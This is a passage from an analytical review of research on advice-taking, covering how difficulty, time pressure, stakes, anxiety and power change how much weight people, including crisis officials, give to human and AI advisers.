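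Kämmer and colleagues describe better evidence from several experiments in which something unrelated to knowledge changed people's confidence. People who worked in a group, or who felt powerful, were more confident and used advice less. Sleep-deprived people were less confident and used it more. These findings suggest that confidence itself affects how much advice people use, though tired people may also be less accurate and therefore right to take more advice. Officials in a crisis may be short of sleep, which could lead them to use more advice, but they usually have power and work in groups, which could lead them to use less.

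The crowd-counting experiments suggest that low confidence is only part of the explanation. Participants were less confident on hard pictures, by more than half a point on a four-point scale. When Bogert and colleagues added confidence and other control variables to their analysis, the effect of difficulty fell from about 0.15 to 0.08. Lower confidence may explain some of the effect, but the analysis can't show how much because the other variables were added too. In the same experiment, people who received algorithmic advice were more confident in their first guesses than people who received the crowd's advice, but still gave the advice more weight.

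Confidence may also have more effect on whether people ask for advice than on how they use it. Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung (2021), in *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making*, used a visual task in which they controlled participants' accuracy and the quality of the advice. Participants sought advice according to their confidence, much as they would under a statistical model of ideal behaviour. But they tended to accept or ignore the advice outright instead of combining it with their own view in the right proportion. People differed greatly in whether they favoured accepting or ignoring it.

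A higher average weight on advice in hard tasks could come from more people adopting the advice completely. Bogert and colleagues report averages, and in their first experiment they excluded 14 people who always adopted the advice or always ignored it. Their results are therefore weak evidence on whether difficulty leads people to adopt advice completely.

People may also have a social reason to seek advice on hard tasks. Wulf describes an experiment by Brooks and colleagues in which people rated a partner, in fact a computer, that either asked them for advice or didn't. Asking made the partner seem more competent when the task was a difficult brain teaser, but not when it was simple addition. An official who worries about looking incompetent may therefore feel freer to consult others on a hard question. The official would then hear more advice, but would not necessarily give more weight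 to any one piece of it.

### What makes a task hard

Researchers call a task hard when the judge is less accurate or less confident, or when the question has no settled answer. A task can be hard in all three ways, but each has a different effect on how much weight advice deserves.

A loss of accuracy raises the benchmark weight only if the judge loses more accuracy than the adviser. The table shows four cases, all with independent errors. The last column shows how much error variance a judge would remove by using the benchmark weight instead of ignoring the advice.

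| Task | Judge's error variance (J) | Adviser's error variance (A) | Benchmark weight | Error variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equally hard for both | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Hard for the judge only | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Harder for the adviser than for the judge | 2 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The blurred photographs belong in the second row and the crowd pictures in the third, with an adviser who was better still. Giving advice more weight on hard tasks would therefore be a mistake in Gino and Moore's experiments but an improvement in those of Bogert and colleagues. The fourth row is the most dangerous for a judge who takes more advice when a task feels hard, because the judge is less accurate than on an easy task yet should give the advice less weight.

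Lower confidence does not change the benchmark unless accuracy changes too. Confidence is still a useful guide when it tracks the judge's accuracy relative to the adviser's, but it misleads when judges notice their own difficulty and overlook the adviser's. For example, a judge in the second row might correctly sense that their own error variance has risen to 4 but assume that the adviser's is still 1. That judge would give the advice a weight of 0.80, when the benchmark is 0.50. Difficulty could plausibly increase reliance on advice in this way even when judges assess their own ability correctly.

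Some questions are hard because nobody can yet know the answer. Suppose an official and an adviser each forecast how many refugees will cross a border next month. Both forecasts will miss partly because of events that neither could foresee. Call the variance of that shared error e. It adds e to J, to A and to the covariance of their errors, and the formula for correlated errors becomes

(J + e − e) / (J + A + 2e − 2e) = J / (J + A)

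The error that both parties share cancels out, so the benchmark depends only on how well each party handles what is predictable, however unpredictable the situation. If the two are equally good at that, the benchmark is 0.50 in both calm and chaotic months. Unpredictability alone therefore gives an official no reason to take more advice, though it may well lower the official's confidence.

People nevertheless seem to give advice more weight on such questions, as Bailey and colleagues found for neutrally described advisers. Kämmer and colleagues describe an experiment by Leong and Zaki in which people forecast whether the price of an imaginary stock would rise or fall. Participants relied on their advisers more than the advisers' records justified, and were slow to correct their optimism about the advisers. This result is better evidence of dependence than a high average weight, because it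 compares people's use of advice with how often the advisers had been right.

Other questions have no correct answer even in hindsight, such as whether a government should accept harsh terms to end a war. An adviser can still get facts wrong or predict consequences badly, but there is no true value to measure the final choice against, so the benchmark doesn't apply. An experiment could measure how far the official moved towards the advice, but not whether that was too far.

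In a crisis, officials are likely to have low confidence and to face questions that nobody can yet answer. In field studies that Kämmer and colleagues review, managers seek more advice when they face greater uncertainty, and officials may do the same. Whether officials should also give an AI adviser more weight depends on whose accuracy falls more. An AI system that can read thousands of field reports in an hour may stay accurate while the official loses track of events, as in the third row of the table. If the crisis is unlike anything in the system's training data, its errors may grow faster than those of an official who knows the people involved, as in the fourth row. The official could feel equally unsure in both cases, even though the advice should get a weight of 0.80 in the first and 0.33 in the second.

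## Whether time pressure raises the weight of advice

Time pressure means a time limit short enough to change how a person judges. It often comes with anxiety, though people can also hurry calmly. Because time pressure makes most tasks harder, it may lead people to take more advice for the same reasons a hard question does. But unlike a blurred photograph, which also makes a question harder, a deadline can reduce the time people have to consider the advice. Researchers have tested the effect of time pressure mostly with automated aids and AI systems. Their results differ, partly because studies give the advice at different points in the task and measure its influence in different ways.

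### What haste could do to a judge

The simplest possibility is that time pressure makes the first judgment less accurate. Suppose judge and adviser are equally accurate, and a deadline doubles the judge's error variance from 1 to 2 while the adviser's stays at 1. The benchmark weight rises from 0.50 to 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67, so judges should take more advice. Judges who discount advice as much as usual lose more accuracy under the deadline. At a weight of 0.30, the final judgment's error variance is 0.58 without the deadline, 0.08 above the minimum, and 1.07 with the deadline, 0.40 above the minimum.

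This assumes that the adviser isn't hurried too. An AI system may give the same forecast whether the official needs it in a minute or a day. A human analyst working to the official's deadline will probably forecast less accurately. If the analyst's and the official's error variances both double, the benchmark stays at 0.50, as with the blurred photographs.

Time pressure could also leave less time for checking advice against the evidence. Someone who can't check will tend to give good and bad advice similar weights, which is one form of dependence. People might also use the advice as a shortcut. An MIT experiment on planning missile strikes, *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2010), started from the hypothesis that people under time pressure rely more on automation to cope with the added workload.

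A deadline could instead lower the weight of advice, because people need time to read a recommendation, compare it with their own estimate and work out a compromise, but no extra time to keep their first answer. If compromising takes the most effort, as Himmelstein and Budescu suggest, time pressure should make compromises rarer, but the mean weight could rise or fall.

Time pressure may raise or lower the weight of advice depending on whether people see the advice before or after giving their own answer. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) treats an AI recommendation as an anchor. People start from the anchor and adjust away from it with effort, and a deadline makes them stop early. If the advice comes first, they should therefore end up closer to it. If they answer first, the same reasoning implies that haste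 should keep them closer to their own answer, because that answer is then the anchor.

### Automated aids that flag a target

The idea that haste increases reliance on machines comes largely from research on automation that predates current AI systems. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had participants look for targets in a simulated drone task with help from a diagnostic aid, varying the aid's reliability and the time available. Participants under time pressure were more likely to go along with the aid. They call this dependence, although they measured reliance in general. The extra reliance improved performance when the aid was highly reliable, but time pressure made performance worse when the aid was unreliable.

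One would expect this if hurried people relied on the aid regardless of its quality. But time pressure also makes people worse at finding targets themselves, which could explain some of the loss with the unreliable aid. The four papers usually cited for the effect all have Rice as first author, so they are not four independent confirmations.

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) expected that an aid might reduce the harm of time pressure, or even make time pressure beneficial. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, they gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds to look for a gun or knife in an X-ray image of a bag. On half of the trials, an aid that was right 85 percent of the time first indicated whether the bag held a threat. Participants could see only a small part of the image at once and moved the visible area with a mouse, so the experimenters could record how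 much of the bag they inspected.

Participants with 5 seconds detected threats less well, even with the aid. They also inspected less of each bag that contained no threat. The shorter limit alone would have a similar effect, because people stop searching once they find a weapon, so less time mainly cuts short the searches of safe bags. The reduced inspection is therefore not clear evidence that participants trusted the aid and stopped looking.

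Rieger and Manzey got a different result with a better aid. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, they asked people to find target letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure made people worse at the task when they worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. People searched less when hurried. They also searched less when they had the aid, which Rieger and Manzey take as a sign that they followed it without checking thoroughly. But with or without time pressure, people with the aid performed worse than the aid would have alone, because they overruled it too often or at the wrong moments.

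Time pressure can also make people worse at judging which recommendations to accept. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice, with either 12 or 25 seconds for each decision. With 12 seconds, they judged less accurately when to accept the advice and reported a higher workload. Showing them more of the reasoning behind the advice, which also takes time to read, made their choices more accurate overall but did not undo the harm of the shorter limit.

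### Advice before or after the first judgment

Swaroop and colleagues directly compared showing people advice with the question and showing it after they had answered. Online participants prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens by working through a set of logical rules. An AI system recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, a valid but second-best one about 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one the rest of the time. Some participants saw its answer and a short explanation along with each puzzle, and some saw them only after answering. A third group got a random mix of puzzles with advice at the start, advice after answering, or no advice, and a comparison group got no advice on any puzzle. A timer showed a recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle, and 20 seconds for reconsidering when the advice came second, but nothing happened when it ran out.

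In the first experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, with the timer on in alternate blocks. Among those who saw the advice first, answers matched the AI's wrong or second-best advice 51 percent of the time without the timer and 56 percent with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked with the timer kept working faster after it was gone, which would hide part of any effect.

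They therefore ran a second experiment with 316 people, who had the timer for the whole 20 minutes or not at all. Accuracy in the table is an average score, with 1 for the best medicine and 0.5 for the second-best:

| When the AI's answer appeared | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Matched inferior AI answers, no timer | Matched inferior AI answers, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – |
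| Before the person's own answer | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| After the person's own answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Random mixture | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

When people saw the AI's advice before answering, they matched far more of its inferior answers under time pressure (p = 0.008). When they answered first and then saw the advice, the rise was smaller, and Swaroop and colleagues call it marginal. In the mixed group, the rate fell. These results only partly fit the idea that people in a hurry stay near whatever they see first, because people who answered first did not move further from the AI's answers under time pressure.

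Some of the matches may be coincidence. Time pressure lowered the accuracy of people without advice from 0.66 to 0.51, so hurried people made more mistakes of their own, and some of those would match the AI's inferior answer even if they had ignored it. The second-best medicine was an especially easy mistake to make independently. When people see the advice first, there is no earlier answer to show whether they would have made the same choice without it.

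The table also shows why more reliance can be reasonable. The AI alone scored 0.70, only slightly better than an unhurried person without advice but much better than a hurried one. Having the advice from the start raised accuracy by 0.11 points without the timer and 0.23 with it. Hurried participants accepted more bad answers, but their overall accuracy was only 0.03 points lower, and they took 41 seconds per puzzle instead of 76. Someone with a queue of urgent decisions might sensibly accept slightly lower accuracy to save that time.

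Seeing the advice first suited some people better than others. Those who followed many of the AI's inferior answers in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. In an exploratory analysis of the mixed group under time pressure, these people scored about 55 percent on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70 percent when they had to answer before seeing it. People who followed fewer inferior answers were about equally accurate either way, and quicker when the advice came first.

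Rieger and Manzey (2020) also varied the order of advice and inspection in their luggage-screening experiments. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray, either alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. When the aid's advice came before the inspection, the shorter limit hurt performance as much with the aid as without it. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter limit hurt only people working alone. Time pressure brought no benefit in either experiment, and people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

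The time limit applied to inspecting the X-ray, so participants may have had as long as ever to consider advice that came later. This result may therefore not contradict the anchoring account, which predicts that hurried people who judge first will cling to their own view. If participants had given the advice the same weight as before, their poorer inspections should have made their final decisions worse. The experiments found no such decline, which suggests that participants relied more on the aid, though a small decline may have gone undetected. Researchers have interpreted the experiments in opposite ways. One later paper cites them as evidence that haste reduces reliance on automation, while another emphasises how often participants agreed with incorrect recommendations.

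Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, set separate limits on the time people had to give a first answer and the time they then had to consider an AI's suggestion. Participants solved spatial reasoning problems and estimated counts. Shortening the first period had different effects in the two tasks. Shortening the second made people less likely to follow the AI, as one would expect if people need time to take in advice.

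A single deadline for the whole decision mixes the two effects. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then showed them an AI system's verdict and let them change their answer. In the timed condition, participants earned a bonus for a correct answer only if they gave it within 30 seconds. People are barely better than chance at this task, and Haduong and Smith chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. Its verdicts therefore carried no information, but participants did not know that.

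Under the deadline, participants who also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT corrected fewer of their own mistakes when the AI was right and abandoned more of their own correct answers when it was wrong. A single switching rate would largely hide these effects, because the first lowers it and the second raises it. Participants who saw the AI's key words highlighted in the review showed the same pattern. Those with no explanation became worse at resisting wrong advice but used correct advice about as much as before. The evidence is stronger for the drop in resistance to wrong advice, because a statistical model of all the groups found no clear change in how often people accepted correct advice.

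One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." Yet the deadline was not very tight, since people typically finished with ten seconds to spare. They took about 20 seconds per review with the deadline and 30 seconds without it, so a visible clock was enough to make them rush.

### The pathology experiment

In most of these experiments, untrained participants chose between fixed answers. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, analyse time pressure among the 28 pathology experts who estimated tumour cells alone and, two weeks later, with an AI system. Each expert judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown, and the same images were timed in both rounds.

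Rosbach and colleagues set the limit at ten seconds per image, the average time of the fastest pilot participant. They had first used a model of how long people need to type and click to arrive at seven seconds, but pilot participants found that too short. A shrinking bar changed colour as time passed. After three-quarters of the countdown, the screen blurred the image and, in the second round, the AI's output as well. Experts could still submit an answer after the time ran out.

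| Measure | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Reliance index | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Regression coefficient of the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Regression coefficient of the expert's own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Correct judgments lost after wrong AI output | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
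| Average error in those cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The rise in the reliance index is statistically significant (p = 0.017), and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that experts relied more on the AI to ease the mental load. They also examined automation bias, using a threshold of 25 percent tumour cells, the minimum share that one method of DNA testing needs. They counted cases in which an expert's own estimate was on the right side of the threshold but moved to the wrong side after the expert saw an AI estimate that was also on the wrong side. Such cases were no more frequent under time pressure, but the errors in them were larger, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as more severe automation bias.

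The evidence for greater severity is weak because it comes from only 19 cases in each condition, and the errors varied widely within each group. The standard deviations in the paper imply that the difference of 8.4 points is about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. Rosbach and colleagues report the difference only descriptively, without a statistical test. Some of the 38 cases may not involve automation bias, since an expert whose estimates hover around 25 percent will sometimes fall on different sides of that line in two readings without any influence from the AI.

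### Whether noise alone could raise the index

Time pressure made the experts' unaided estimates less accurate and probably less consistent, and less consistent estimates can raise the reliance index by themselves. A calculation could show whether this effect is large enough to explain the index's rise from 0.48 to 0.54.

Consider an expert whose weight of advice is always 0.40. The expert's first estimate is 40 percent and the AI's is 60, so the advice should bring the second estimate to 48. But the expert's reading drifts ten points up or down over the two weeks. If it drifts up, the expert answers 58, and the index is 18 / (2 + 18) = 0.90. If it drifts down, the expert answers 38, and the index is 2 / (22 + 2) = 0.08. The average is 0.49.

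If time pressure increases the drift by 13 percent, the same proportion by which it raised the experts' average error, the two answers become 59.3 and 36.7. Their index values are 0.97 and 0.12, which average 0.54. The average index has risen by about as much as it did in the experiment, even though the weight of advice has not changed.

The result depends on the size of the drift. If the drift grew from 5 points to 5.65, the index would be 0.40 both times, because neither answer would fall outside the range between the first estimate and the AI's. A drift of 10 points is plausible for experts whose average error was more than 13 points, but the experiment can't confirm it. A second round without the AI would have shown how far estimates drift by themselves, with and without the countdown.

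The regression avoids the problem with direction, but it relies on the expert's unaided estimate, which is an imperfect measure of what the expert generally thinks about an image. The noisier this measure is, the more the regression understates the influence of the expert's own opinion. It attributes part of that influence to the AI, because the AI's estimate and the expert's opinion both track the true percentage. Noisier first estimates under time pressure could therefore lower the expert's coefficient and raise the AI's, which is the pattern in the table. Rosbach and colleagues also do not test whether the AI's coefficient differs between the two conditions. The standard errors they report for subsets of similar size are 0.03 to 0.04, so a difference of 0.07 could be due to chance.

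Even if the rise was real, it might have been justified. If errors keep the same general shape, an average error that is 13 percent larger implies an error variance about 27 percent larger. For an expert who was as accurate as the AI to begin with, the benchmark weight would rise from 0.50 to 1.27 / 2.27 = 0.56, and the experts' reliance index rose by the same 0.06. Equal accuracy is a reasonable starting point because the AI was closer to the truth than the unaided expert in 297 of the 531 cases that Rosbach and colleagues compared.

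The experts' accuracy shows no sign of harm either. The countdown raised their average error by 1.7 points when they worked alone and by 0.5 points when they had the AI. The difference is not statistically significant, but its direction is consistent with the AI protecting experts from haste.

Experts would show dependence more directly if they gave good and bad advice more similar weights when hurried. Over the whole experiment, the AI's coefficient was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's and 0.30 when it was further away. That gap probably exaggerates how well experts could tell good advice from bad. When a first estimate is far off by chance, the second tends to move back towards the truth, and so towards an accurate AI's estimate, whether or not the expert looks at the advice. Rosbach and colleagues do not report the comparison separately for the timed images,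 so this form of dependence remains untested.

Professional experience made more difference than time pressure. The index fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, or by 0.18 between pathologists with under five years and those with more than fifteen. Experienced pathologists may have trusted their own judgment more. They may also have given more consistent readings, which would lower the index without any difference in trust.

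### Human advisers

Very few experiments vary a time limit and present the adviser as a person. The closest are two student theses, which provide weaker evidence than a larger published experiment would.

For the Utrecht University master's thesis *Under Pressure*, van Rossum (2025) asked 74 people to judge patterns resembling QR codes, with advice from either a human or an AI. Each adviser was right 60 or 80 percent of the time, and participants worked both with and without time pressure. Van Rossum analysed the results with a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence from a starting point towards one of two answers. Advice mainly shifted the starting point towards the recommended answer, so participants needed less evidence to agree with it.

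Time pressure made people more inclined to agree with a human adviser who was right 80 percent of the time, but not with a less accurate human or an equally accurate AI. When people had enough time, they tended to disagree with an AI that was right 60 percent of the time, and time pressure weakened that tendency. Disagreeing by default was a mistake, because in a choice between two answers, advice that is right 60 percent of the time is still better than a coin toss. Both effects made people more willing to follow advice that was better than chance, so neither amounts to dependence.

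In *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, Voorter (2026) found that people followed advice equally often with and without a timer, whether the advice was labelled as coming from ChatGPT or from another participant. The 71 participants, nearly all young psychology students, played a game in which they saw advice and decided whether to trust another player with money. The timer appeared in the second half of the game.

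This null result is weak evidence. Everyone played the timed half last, so practice or boredom could have offset an effect of haste. Voorter had calculated that the study needed at least 104 participants. The game also recorded only whether the final choice matched the advice, without an initial judgment to compare it with.

The hurried version of the life-expectancy experiment by Trouche and colleagues adds little evidence about time pressure, because it set no deadline. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether haste changes the weight people give to human advice, or whether it raises the weight of AI advice more than that of human advice.

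### Deadlines closer to real work

Officials rarely face a ten-second countdown. Rosbach and colleagues make a similar point about pathologists, whose time pressure normally comes from a heavy caseload rather than a timer on each case. Someone with a heavy caseload can spend extra time on a doubtful case, which a countdown prevents.

*Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested longer time limits, giving 40 experienced freelance developers either one hour or four hours to build a small web application with any AI tools they liked. The researchers used recordings of screens and keystrokes to estimate how many steps each developer would have needed without AI, and what share of those steps the tools saved. The share was 45 percent with the one-hour limit and 31 percent with the four-hour limit (p = 0.018). Developers with the shorter limit delegated more of the work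 to the tools and interacted with them less. They also kept a larger fraction of the AI-written code (0.15 against 0.05), but that difference was not statistically significant.

The developers were delegating rather than taking advice, because they had no first judgment to revise. Padmakumar and colleagues ran the experiment to validate their measure, and they chose time pressure because they considered its effect on reliance well established. The studies they cite for this include those by Rice, Swaroop, Haduong and Rosbach, whose results are less uniform than that suggests.

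*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) tested the participants who most resemble officials in a crisis, 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. They acted as drone operators and had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies, sometimes with civilians, allied troops or infrastructure at risk. In some blocks of trials, an AI system made a recommendation after they had reviewed the scenario.

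Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI, but the only effect on attack decisions they report came from the type of scenario. Participants attacked in 96 percent of the scenarios with a clear case for attack and 60 percent of the morally difficult ones. The analysis measured how often people attacked, not how often they agreed with the AI, so time pressure could have made them follow its recommendations more closely without changing the overall attack rate. Participants did feel less responsible for their decisions when they had the AI and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it, and 73 with 15 seconds and 71 with 4 seconds.

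Officials with a deadline of hours or days can choose how to divide the time, and the experiments suggest that their choice could raise or lower their reliance on an AI system's advice. An official who opens the AI's recommendation at the start and has no time to work through the problem resembles Swaroop's hurried participants, who matched many more of the AI's bad answers. One who spends the day forming a view and reads the recommendation in the last few minutes is closer to the people in Cao's experiment who had little time to weigh the AI's suggestion and followed it less.

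## How stakes, anxiety and power change the use of advice

In the 1960s the political scientist Charles Hermann defined a crisis as a situation that threatens important goals, leaves little time to decide and takes decision-makers by surprise. A time limit in a laboratory reproduces only the shortage of time. Participants who search X-rays against a clock have little to lose, and they know about the clock before they start. Whether time is short also depends on the decision. President Kennedy announced a blockade six days after learning of Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, which was little time for a choice that risked nuclear war.

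Kämmer and colleagues describe the usual judge in an advice experiment as someone who works alone, holds no office, decides within minutes and will never deal with the adviser again. Officials in a crisis, by contrast, have power over others, may be frightened or angry, and will have to answer for the result. Psychologists have mostly studied these influences separately. They have hardly studied surprise, although it makes the benchmark weight even harder to establish.

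### High stakes

High stakes justify taking more trouble to get advice, but they do not by themselves justify giving it more weight. Suppose an error does k times as much harm in a crisis as in ordinary times. The expected harm from every possible weight is then k times as high, so the best weight is still J / (J + A). As with the blurred photographs, only the gain from using the advice grows.

People do not always follow this rule. In *Taking Advice*, experienced judges took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, so Harvey and Fischer thought that people take advice partly to share responsibility. Taking more advice for this reason need not hurt accuracy, because a judge who usually gives advice a weight of 0.25 must double it to reach 0.5, the benchmark for an equally good adviser.

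The sums in such experiments are small. *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, by Løhre and Halkjelsvik, instead analyses 49 contestants on a Norwegian television show, *Alle mot 1* ("All against 1"). Contestants have 30 seconds to estimate a quantity, such as how far a cow walks in 24 hours, and win the round by coming closer than the average of the viewers playing along on an app. Three times in each episode they can get advice before giving a final answer: once from friends or family, once from celebrities in the studio and once as the average answer from their home town. Later rounds are worth more, and the last one decides whether the contestant keeps the money. The average sum at stake in that round was 46,490 kroner, about a month's pay in Norway, and the most anyone could win was about 100,000 kroner, or $10,000.

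Contestants gave advice a mean weight of 0.58. They adopted it outright 22 percent of the time and rejected it outright 12 percent. In the laboratory studies that Løhre and Halkjelsvik use for comparison, people adopted advice in 2 to 13 percent of cases and rejected it in 25 to 60 percent.

The size of the stakes may not explain the difference. Contestants saved their advice for the valuable rounds, and each extra 1,000 kroner at stake raised the chance that they would ask for it by about 2 percentage points. But in the final round, the weight they gave the advice had almost no correlation with the amount at stake (r = 0.001). That analysis included only 39 contestants, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. Still, the pattern is consistent with the formula, under which higher stakes justify seeking more advice but not giving it more weight.

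Other features of the show could have raised the weight contestants gave to advice. The questions were hard, contestants chose when to ask, and the advisers usually explained their estimates face to face. A serious subject may also matter, even when nothing is at stake. Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite an experiment in which general practitioners estimated the cancer risk of fictional patients and gave an algorithm's advice a mean weight of 0.54.

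Contestants did not clearly take too much advice, either. Their own estimates missed by 21 percent of the answer scale on average, and their advisers' by 20 to 22 percent, which puts the benchmark close to 0.50. Contestant and adviser erred in the same direction in 117 of 147 cases, so combining their estimates did little to reduce the error. The average error would have been 22 percent of the scale if contestants had always ignored or always adopted the advice, and 21 percent if they had always averaged the two estimates.

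### Answering for the decision

Contestants made their choices in front of their advisers and, in the fifth season, an average of 663,000 viewers. Løhre and Halkjelsvik suggest that this publicity may have led contestants to give advice more weight, because rejecting it could look ungrateful and adopting it spreads the blame for a wrong answer. Officials are more strongly accountable, since a parliament, a court or an inquiry may later require them to justify what they did.

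Accountability can make officials more or less likely to follow advice, depending on which mistake would bring more blame. Suppose an official would receive 10 units of blame for overruling good advice and 2 for following bad advice, and let p be the chance that the advice is right. Following it is safer whenever 10p is greater than 2(1 − p), or when p is above about 17 percent, so the official would follow even some advice that is probably wrong. If an inquiry would punish uncritical obedience more harshly, and the two amounts were reversed, the official should overrule any advice with less than about an 83 percent chance of being right.

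The official's opinion of the adviser has not changed in either case. A rule that requires written reasons for overruling an AI system, but not for following it, could therefore make officials rely on the system even if they privately doubt it. Requiring reasons for both would weaken that incentive and might lead officials to check the advice more carefully.

### Anxiety and anger

Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer (2012), in *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern*, report eight experiments on anxiety, which Brooks also included in her dissertation, *Worry at Work* (2013). In one, 102 students guessed the weights of three strangers from photographs. Some then watched a film clip of a climbing accident, and the rest watched a documentary about fish. When the students guessed again, 90 percent of the anxious group asked for advice, compared with 72 percent of the calm group. Among those who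 received advice, the mean weight given to it was 0.55 in the anxious group and 0.39 in the calm group. Because all the students made their first guesses before the film, anxiety could not have made those guesses worse, so the anxious students had no better reason than the calm ones to take the advice.

Another experiment resembled a crisis more closely. Students had three minutes to solve a mathematics problem that nobody in a pilot study had solved in that time. Before starting, they received a note recommending one of five answers. The recommended answer was chosen by 68 percent of those who heard music from the film *Psycho* through headphones, compared with 41 percent of those who heard Handel.

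Gino and colleagues attribute anxious people's greater use of advice to lower self-confidence. Anxiety also slowed people on a test of attention, but this did not account for the effect. Brooks describes the anxious group in the mathematics experiment as less confident, yet the averages she prints indicate higher confidence in the anxious group (3.62) than in the calm one (3.00).

It also matters whether anxious people could still tell good advice from bad. In two experiments, participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar and then learned something about their adviser before revising:

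| What participants learned about the adviser | Weight of advice, calm | Weight of advice, anxious |
|---|---|---|
| Was within 25 cents of the right answer 80 percent of the time | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Was within 25 cents of the right answer 50 percent of the time | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Earned money when the participant was accurate | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Earned money when the participant's estimate was too high | 0.15 | 0.61 |

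Calm participants gave less weight to the adviser with the poorer record and to the one with a conflict of interest, but anxious participants did not. In each experiment, however, all participants saw the same advice, so the table shows how people responded to a description of the adviser.

In a further experiment, some participants saw a typical guess as advice, while others saw figures that were on average $5.29 too high or $9.90 too low. Calm participants gave the extreme figures less weight, but anxious participants did not. The evidence for a difference between the groups was weaker here (p = 0.08), as it was in the conflict-of-interest experiment.

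Anxious participants treated good and bad advice alike, which is dependence, but this did not necessarily leave them worse off. In a pilot study, guesses about the jars averaged $2.30 too low, with a standard deviation of about $3.80. If guesses follow a bell curve, only about 4 percent of people would come within 25 cents of the right answer. An adviser who came that close half the time was far better than most participants and deserved a weight well above 0.11. The weights anxious participants gave were probably closer to the benchmark for both advisers.

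Threats can also make officials angry. *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love* (Gino and Schweitzer, 2008) used the same kind of task with 109 students. The mean weight of advice was 0.17 after a film clip of a man being treated unfairly, 0.27 after a neutral clip and 0.55 after one meant to inspire gratitude. A second experiment produced nearly the same figures. Gino and Schweitzer attribute the pattern to trust, which anger lowers and gratitude raises. On this evidence, a leader angered by an attack would take less advice, while a frightened one would take more.

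Doubts about Gino's data apply to both papers. The Many Co-Authors register records that she was involved in collecting the data for at least five of the eight anxiety experiments, and the co-authors answered "don't know" for the other three. It also lists her involvement in both experiments in the anger paper. Schweitzer, her only co-author on that paper, states there that he never had the raw data and cannot reproduce the results. The register does not check these answers, and they do not show that anyone falsified data, but they make independent replication more important.

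The films and music also had nothing to do with the task. Gino and colleagues consider this a cautious test, because anxiety about the decision itself should have a stronger effect. But anxiety about the decision can also be informative. A minister who is anxious because nothing like this has happened before is probably less accurate than usual, and may be right to give advice more weight. Few studies have directly tested how people use advice under acute stress, with a racing heart and a real threat, and a few minutes of a climbing film are a weak substitute for those conditions.

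### Power

Anyone with the authority to decide in a national crisis has a great deal of power, and power seems to make people use advice less. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports this effect in four studies. One surveyed 208 people about to start a business degree, most of them still working full-time. They rated their own power and confidence, and their co-workers rated how readily they took advice. In another, participants reported how powerful they felt and then completed an advice task. The other two were experiments that manipulated power.

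People with more power took less advice, and greater confidence in their own judgment helped to explain why. In the last experiment, the powerful participants' final answers were also less accurate. Taking less advice is reasonable for people who have risen to power through better judgment, but in these experiments the researchers created the sense of power themselves, so it did not reflect skill.

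See and colleagues' results went against the prediction that power makes people more receptive to good advice, at least when they are making factual estimates. They had considered that prediction because powerful people tend to concentrate on whatever serves their goals, and good advice serves the goal of being right. See later warned in an NYU Stern press release that power in government "may induce a mindset that prevents them from taking advice". Applying the findings to government is a large step, since the people in the survey were 28 years old on average and supervised about seven others.

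In *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012) examined whether powerful people discount even experts' advice. In their first experiment, 107 students guessed people's weights, wrote about a time when they had power over someone, a time when someone had power over them, or a trip to the supermarket, and then guessed again with advice. The more powerful they felt, the less they used the advice. In later experiments, people with little or ordinary power gave experts' advice more weight than novices' advice, while those who felt powerful discounted both equally.

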